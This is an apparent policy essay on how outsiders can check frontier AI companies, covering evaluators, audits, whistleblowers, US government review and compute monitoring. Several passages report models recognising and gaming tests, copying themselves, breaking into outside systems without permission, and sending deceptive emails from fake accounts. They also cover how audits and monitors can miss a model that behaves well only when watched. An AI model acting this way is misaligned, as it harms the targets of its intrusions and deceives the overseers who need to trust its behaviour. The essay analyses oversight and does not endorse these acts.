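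Access to a model's weights can partly help evaluators deal with models that recognise tests. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity they associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. An evaluator who could only query the model could not have run that experiment. Evaluators can also study records of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Neither method can prove that a model will behave well, since researchers may not find all the relevant activity and a model might misbehave only when it has an unusually good opportunity.

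### Tests that are too easy, and testers who disagree

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) stressed in January that this is not how long an AI can work alone, and that readers often overstate the precision of the figures. Time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since METR introduced the measure.

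METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model solves nearly every task, its horizon might be 20 hours or 100, and the tests can't show which. Longer tasks take a lot of work to make, because someone has to do them to find out how long they take. Timing fifty 40-hour tasks would alone take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. A law that set a capability threshold at 40 hours would today depend on measurements that the leading evaluator considers unreliable.

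As tests become less informative, evaluators depend more on what the company tells them. When METR (2026) checked Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied primarily on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member, and background information on earlier models. It supplemented these with its own tests and had ten business days of access, with the model's reasoning visible. This was probably a sensible use of the time, but it was closer to reviewing Anthropic's disclosures than to verifying them.

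Competent testers can also reach opposite verdicts, as Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory did on whether models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves. Unequal access cannot explain the disagreement, because anyone could download these models. Fudan's researchers gave each model tools and a goal, and reported that Meta's model produced a separate, working copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Other testers can reasonably choose different tools, allow fewer attempts, or require a model to copy itself onto a machine it was never meant to reach. A rule against models that can replicate themselves therefore needs to specify the test, and that test may go out of date almost as fast as the model.

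### Who chooses the auditor, and who may publish

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. But Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025 and helps its own clients adopt Claude, so it has a business reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

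Even an unpaid evaluator can be too close to the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

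The objection about authority is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot remove its supervisors. METR has still published unwelcome findings, including the miscounted survey answer and the criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, which a captured evaluator would probably have softened. These findings support METR's integrity so far, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if a finding threatened to delay a major release.

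Anthropic has loosened its control over what METR publishes, though not steadily.

| METR's review, 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release (1 September) | Company scores, questionnaire, interview; ten business days of queries | Could review and edit a summary that METR then signed off |
| Misalignment (20 October) | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
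| Speed of AI research (5 November) | Private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information, and did; METR could disclose this |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the embedded team's conclusions. However, the company can still remove facts that support them. METR has the right to disclose that a finding depends on redacted evidence, which is a useful protection because readers at least know that something is missing and how much it matters.

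Anthropic also chose METR. Companies that select their own auditors can avoid strict ones, and an auditor who hopes to be given access again has a reason to be agreeable. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028. A government could go further by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers.

### Proposals for audit standards

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards for such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, much as outside evaluators already do. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The institute considers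 the highest level strong enough to support an international agreement.

The levels would make it harder for a company to advertise a two-week test as an "independent audit" without saying how much the auditor saw. They would also let lawmakers require more assurance as models become more dangerous. But deception-resistant auditing of a frontier developer is still largely a research goal, and a label could falsely reassure people if auditors awarded it before the methods existed.

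In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors have enough to audit against yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. Cotra argues that investigators should therefore start by producing evidence, much as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident but writes in a personal capacity.

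Publication would let companies copy each other's precautions, which they find legally and socially difficult to discuss in private. It would also bring in scientists who do not profit from faster development, and let outsiders judge the evaluators, so that a company would gain less by picking a friendly one. Six weeks after the essay, METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed fell well short of this ideal because of the redactions. Cotra had expected some conflict with trade secrets, but how quickly a company is improving its models is among the things rivals most want to know.

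The two proposals suit different questions. An auditor can already check records to see whether filters ran on every conversation, or whether staff tested a model before using it. Whether a model has hidden aims is still an open scientific question, and an auditor's certificate would not settle it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic.

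### What only employees know

An auditor asks for documents and meets the people the company makes available, but employees know which documents to ask for. They also hear when a manager shortens a test to meet a launch date, when a team stops writing things down, or when an explanation to a regulator leaves out awkward facts. If a company kept a model off its list of internal systems, the people running it might be the only ones who could tell an outsider it existed.

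Several disclosures about OpenAI in 2024 came from insiders. Employees told *The Washington Post* that the company had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. *The New York Times* reported, from inside sources, that a hacker had stolen details of the company's technology from an internal forum in early 2023. Executives had told staff but not the public or law enforcement, because they judged that no customer data was affected and that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. By the time the public heard about these events, the testing was over and the theft was more than a year old.

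Insiders could lose money by speaking out. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares and released most of them from the agreements. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities. The company said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

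These agreements kept embarrassing facts from the public. They also made the silence of former staff hard to interpret, because outsiders could not tell who was satisfied and who had signed an agreement. Once OpenAI gave up the threat, silence became slightly better evidence that former staff were satisfied.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws have usually protected people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

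California's SB 53 met part of this request. It forbids frontier developers to punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. This protection applies even if the company has broken no rule. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

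SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who found hidden test results by chance would have to rely on California's older labour law, which protects people who report a breach of law but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. Contractors are also outside SB 53's special protection, although they may do the testing. Even a covered employee is not protected by SB 53 if they go straight to a newspaper. That limit makes sense when the disclosure would include details of a weapon, but it means the public learns of a warning only if officials pass it on.

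In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it extends to contractors and former staff. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the United States. None of these laws would help an employee who told a foreign government that a company had breached a treaty, and prosecutors might see that as more like espionage than whistleblowing.

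Legal protection also does not remove every risk to a whistleblower's career. A court can order a company to reinstate someone, but few companies build frontier models, and a person known for reporting one may struggle to find work at another. Employees cannot report what they have not seen, and Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of the agent records that its monitors flag. As agents take over more of the research, fewer people will witness it.

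### How far imperfect checks help

Audits and whistleblowers can change a company's behaviour without catching every breach. Suppose an auditor has a 20% chance of finding a breach and an employee has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, so that the chance of at least one of them exposing it is 28%. If the fine is €300 million, the auditor alone would deter breaches worth less than €60 million to the company, and the two together would deter those worth less than €84 million. Companies that expect to be checked may also look harder for breaches themselves.

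Anthropic's handling of its security incidents gives this reply some support. In July the company scanned about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which its models had entered outside systems without permission. The scan missed a set of records that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found these in August because it was gathering material to share with METR, which had not yet examined anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further case as serious.

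Auditors are best at finding what a company has overlooked, because a cooperative company will show them its records. They are much worse at finding a model or document that the company hides. Employees are more useful in that case, because hiding something usually takes several people, and each of them is a possible witness. Neither auditors nor employees offer much protection against a model that behaves well whenever the situation looks like a test and leaves nothing unusual in the records people read.

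Timing limits what both auditors and whistleblowers can establish. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, seven months before Anthropic found it, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company later released. A discovery that late can justify a fine or a better monitor, but is no help in deciding whether to release the model.

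## Is it enough if a company's home government sees its models in private?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give US security agencies access to their most capable models before release. The government can examine them without showing the results to anyone else. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the signed order allows only 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

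### How the American review works

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to build a classified set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building a model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials and the developer choose them together. The partners can then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable one.

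Every step is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence or any other compulsory approval. Just Security points out that the president could lawfully have imposed such a requirement only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress.

Officials had 60 days to work out the details with developers. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know about it. There was no sign of a release by early December.

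Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the briefing. The table combines the order with the framework's contents as reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

| | Order of 2 June | Reported contents of the framework | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber ability | Closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk | How officials define either condition |
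| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days, with models as close to launch as possible | What happens if officials want longer |
| Who judges | NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies carry out the review | What result would lead them to ask for a delay |
| Security | Protection against leaks, insiders and theft of trade secrets | High-security environments, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access | Whether those limits apply to the company's own staff |
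| Trusted partners | Government and developer choose them together | Nothing reported | The list and the criteria |
| Foreign governments | Not mentioned | Nothing reported | Whether a company may share a model with them |

Nolan thinks the limits on employees' access may keep a company's own staff from using a model while the government examines it. If so, the framework would briefly restrict internal deployment, but only of models the company had chosen to submit.

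The framework also appears to exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported this the day after the meeting. The exemption would cover the Chinese models that most worry US officials, which are made by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies would have little reason to give the NSA a preview, and officials can test an open model once it is public. But some American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed ones that look "government-approved".

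### How voluntary it is in practice

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version. Conner writes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the controls took the models away from Americans as well.

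Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company objected to making such reviews "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Conner argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The argument is persuasive for models that companies want to sell, because a developer that has just seen a rival lose access to its market will find it hard to refuse a request. Even without that threat, developers that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

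The pressure is much weaker for a model that a company never plans to release. The company would lose no customers if the government put export controls on it, although a ban on foreign users could affect its foreign staff. The government would also have to know the model existed. The American system can therefore be too coercive for companies that release products and too weak for companies that keep their best models in-house.

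### What the companies promised in September

On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It was meant to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Bello notes that the order defines "super intelligence" as the technologies the old term already covered. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for AI that is smarter than humans in all areas, which current systems are not. If the word covers every AI system, governments lose a convenient name for a point at which they might want to check systems more closely.

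The same day, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes passages in which the companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. At each company, an internal team and an independent evaluator will each check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors will receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

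The accord is much broader than the June order, which concerns models' cyber abilities shortly before release. But reports under the accord go to the company's own board, not to any public authority. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

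A board committee could still do some good. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors who heard regularly from the safety team might have learned of the warnings and could have overruled the executives. But outsiders would not know what the directors had heard or whether they had acted.

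The signatories disagreed little in public, but not all of them treated the accord as sufficient. Amodei called it only "a start". Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord does not commit anyone to doing so.

### Why a private review can work

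The case for private review is clearest in cybersecurity, where publishing a flaw too early helps criminals. The June order also created a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate finding such flaws and distributing fixes. A government that learns of a dangerous ability a month early can use that time to prepare, even if it never publishes what it found.

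Government agencies may also be better than a company at judging the danger. The NSA knows about unpublished attack techniques, so it can better tell whether a model has discovered something new or repeated what skilled attackers already do. Much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's advice on building weapons is secret too. Keeping the tests secret also prevents developers from training a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

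Companies have been willing to cooperate on these terms. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since done the same. The institute concludes that the government does not need coercive powers to meet its goals. Voluntary access also started years before Congress could agree on a law.

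*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a different case for the June order. A compulsory system would need a benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the order tells agencies to build one. If Congress later required reviews, the agencies would already have tests and staff experienced in using them. This is a good reason to value the benchmark if it works, but outsiders cannot yet judge whether it does.

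### What the home government may still miss

The benchmark in the June order measures only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold. The reported framework refers more broadly to national security risks, which might close this gap, but officials have not clearly defined the phrase.

The review also comes late. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely for 42 days before partners got access. If the order had applied then and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have gotten access twelve days after the staff did. It would probably have gotten access even later, because companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch.

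The 30 days might not begin at all for a model that is never released, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could have asked the government about that model during development, but the order would not have required it to. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the LawAI research institute said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

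The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises practical concerns. Major developers could decline to take part, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order relied on existing budgets, so it was unclear how agencies would pay for some of the work. Collecting sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems could also attract attackers, so companies might reasonably worry about the government's security.

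Smaller developers are also at a disadvantage because they do not know the rules. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Those companies can plan their launches around it, while a smaller competitor may not know whether its model is covered. By September, according to Stan, a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. The government could publish it without revealing its tests, as it already does with export controls.

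Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to check the government. Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to have the company treated as a "supply chain risk". Outsiders who cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether officials restricted the models because they were dangerous or because the administration disliked the company. Conner also warns that a government could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

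Critics who want very different policies share this concern. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, expects the closed process to produce more arbitrary and burdensome rules than the previous administration's. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possible override by Congress. With these safeguards, the government could still keep the details of a dangerous capability secret, because a judge can examine classified evidence in private and Congress can receive a fuller account than the public.

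### Why other governments cannot rely on a secret finding

Suppose an American company releases a model and the US government does not comment. A foreign government cannot tell whether the NSA tested the model and found little danger, found a danger and judged it acceptable, or never saw it. Even a public statement that the model had passed would not help much, because the foreign government would not know what the test was or what counted as passing.

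A foreign government would also have reason to doubt the tester's motives. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on using AI for national security. It directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Some agencies therefore have to both judge how dangerous these models are and use them. If a model were excellent at breaking into foreign networks, the US government might prefer to use that ability quietly. A rival state would expect this, and an ally might too.

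The order does not mention sharing models or findings with allies. It lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and its text does not require trusted partners to be American. Conner raises several open questions, including whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The June controls on Anthropic showed that Washington was prepared to cut off foreign users at short notice, including those in friendly countries.

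Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the American system raises questions of access and sovereignty for other countries, because the US government shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks of the order. A country whose hospitals and banks depend on an American model therefore needs to know both whether the model is safe and whether it will still have access next month, but a classified review gives it neither assurance.

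### What national institutes can see by agreement

Foreign governments can sometimes test a model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute examines frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with leading developers. Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the one the American framework provides. In July 2026 the institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so at least one ally had access to leading American models shortly after the June controls.

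Those tests show why a government might want its own access. The institute gave the models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer could not have done. It found 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents. The institute published the result, so other governments learned from it too.

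The tests also caused some of the trouble they were meant to investigate. The models used fake accounts and sent deceptive emails, and the institute's researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. A foreign government that seeks access to dangerous models therefore needs to have secure facilities for testing them, in addition to knowing what to ask.

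The institutes' access has similar limits to the American review. Under their agreements with the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI provide major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. An institute that depends on a company's consent may also find it awkward to ask about a model the company has not mentioned. Even so, more countries are building this capacity, including Germany, which has announced its own AI security institute.

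Tests by several governments can be more credible than a test by one. Suppose a government would keep an alarming result to itself half the time. If three governments tested the same model and decided independently, all three would stay silent only one time in eight. In practice the improvement would be smaller because allies coordinate what they keep secret, and it would disappear if the company showed all three the same weaker version of its model.

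In October 2026 Bello proposed that Canada and the EU use their summit in Montreal to jointly demand visibility into what leading AI companies are building. Bello argues that the systems most likely to cross important thresholds are internal ones that outsiders cannot see. Neither the United States nor China has kept its rules steady enough for others to rely on. The United States revoked its compute-based reporting requirement in 2025, and China's final 2023 rules exempted unreleased systems that an earlier draft had covered. Canada and the EU already have some common ground, because Canada's prime minister and the European Commission both backed the Finnish-Norwegian call for a new institution.

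A joint demand from Canada and the EU would have more force than a Canadian one alone. The EU has a large market and can already demand documents from developers under the AI Act. Companies would also have less work if both governments asked the same questions. But the two would have the least leverage over models that never reach either market, which are the ones Bello most wants governments to see.

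The US government could also forbid the companies to comply. Canada and the EU would then have to bargain with Washington, whose position on international rules makes agreement uncertain. Even if they gained access, other countries would have to trust a Canadian and European finding instead of an American one. Canada and the EU could reduce that problem by publishing the threshold and whether a model had crossed it, without revealing the test questions or the company's secrets.

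## Can regulators govern through chips and data centres instead?

A government that can't get inside an AI company can still photograph its data centres and track the chips it buys. Many proposals for international rules start with chips and data centres. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, only a few factories can make them, and the largest sites draw as much power as a city. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls this supply chain a chokepoint that governments "can actually grip".

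In principle, governments could use that control to cap the size of anyone's training runs without reading a company's code or relying on its reports. The cap would apply before a model existed, so a company could not avoid it by keeping the model in-house, as it can with duties that begin at release. Foreign governments can also look at data centres by satellite without asking permission.

### Where governments could watch the supply chain

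Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips, but few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces the main bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need.

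Most finished chips go to a handful of buyers. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. An American regulator could therefore learn a good deal about both developers from these cloud companies, which know how many chips they rent out and for how long.

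Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for monitoring compute under an international agreement. Monitors would have to follow new chips from the factory to a known site, find existing chips that nobody has declared, and ensure nobody uses the chips at known sites to break the agreement. New chips are easier to monitor because inspectors could track each one through production, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

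The research covers only what is technically possible. Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and American authorities would all have to cooperate, some against the commercial interests of their countries' most valuable companies. China would also have to admit inspectors to its chip factories, or the system would cover only chips made elsewhere.

### What a compute threshold measures

A compute threshold turns the size of a training run into a legal line. Developers can estimate the compute for pre-training with a common rule of thumb:

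training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

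6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws, so the EU would presume the model to be risky, while California's SB 53 would not cover it.

The estimate needs adjusting for some models. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only those. Reinforcement learning and other post-training add compute that the formula leaves out.

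An outsider who doesn't know how many parameters a model has or how many tokens it was trained on can still estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run. A regulator can use this estimate to check a developer's figure, provided it knows which chips the run used.

President Biden's 2023 executive order also based its reporting duty on compute. It required companies to report on their largest training runs and share their safety measures, until the Trump administration ended the duty in 2025. State laws still use compute to determine which developers they cover, but each developer initially counts its own computing operations.

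Proposals for international agreements differ widely in how much computation they would allow for training AI. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten studied would prohibit training above a specific threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip that researchers use as a standard unit of computing capacity.

Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a threshold that once covered a dangerous model may later miss an equally dangerous one. At the same time, bigger data centres bring more models over the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it grows elevenfold in two years, and a threshold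 that once covered only a few exceptional models starts to cover routine ones. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up with algorithms, but then they would have to monitor more people and much smaller sites.

### How much outsiders can already see

Outsiders can find AI data centres without official powers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers do this using news reports, company announcements, building permits and satellite images. Unlike warehouses, AI data centres have large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

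Cooling equipment is particularly informative. Researchers count the units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat a building can shed, how much power its computers can therefore use, and how many chips that power could run. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where the researchers could check their power estimates against other figures, such as a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

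The coverage of Epoch AI's data centre database is growing quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That share is out of date and probably comes from the first version of the database, which *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described as covering 13 large American sites. By September 2026 the database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites, and by 3 December it covered 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States.

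The 20.2 million figure is apparently in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip may count as two or more. Google's five million H100-equivalents make up about a quarter of Epoch's world total, which is consistent with a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

Ownership is easier to trace than location. Epoch linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for a very large project. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest AI data centre, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data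 Centers*. The missing chips are more likely to be scattered among many small owners, but the sales records are not enough to confirm this.

Satellite images can reliably reveal unannounced data centres down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that one study does not establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

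Smaller sites are harder to find because they look like ordinary commercial buildings and there are far more of them. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Very small clusters are also hard to identify from utility records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity.

All these limits assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could conceal a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. To find such a site, investigators would depend more on informants, financial records and intelligence work than on photographs.

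### What a site at the edge of detection could train

Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on the compute threshold. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run achieves 40% of that. A site with 10,000 chips then performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. It needs 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and thresholds.

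| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Satellite detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | Infeasible |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | Unreliable |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | Mostly reliable |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Reliable |

Satellites work fairly well for checking a limit of 10²⁶ operations, because a site too small for them to find would need most of a year, and probably much longer, to exceed it. They are nearly useless as the main check on the strictest proposal, a ban above 10²⁴, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could break it in a month. A treaty with a low threshold would have to rely on tracking every chip from the factory, and that tracking would not cover chips that had gone missing before it began.

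The calculation depends on how developers train their models. Epoch believes most frontier runs now use a less precise 8-bit number format. An H100 is nearly twice as fast in that format as assumed here, so at the same 40% efficiency, the 290 days would fall to about 146. New training methods that need less communication between chips could also let a developer spread one run over several smaller sites.

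At the other extreme, if Colossus 2 devoted all its chips to one run, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. The site would be impossible to miss, but a satellite image would not show whether the run had happened. An inspector would have to arrive very quickly or rely on the operator's records.

### What a count of chips leaves out

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different capabilities, because developers use different data, algorithms and post-training. A regulator who knew exactly how much compute went into a model would still have to test it to learn whether it could help someone make a weapon. Compute is more useful for deciding which models to test.

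A data centre also looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running agents that do the company's own research. Outsiders' rough knowledge of how developers divide their compute comes mainly from figures from OpenAI, which used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and half to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Outsiders are uncertain even about how much compute other developers have in total.

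| Developer | Estimated compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

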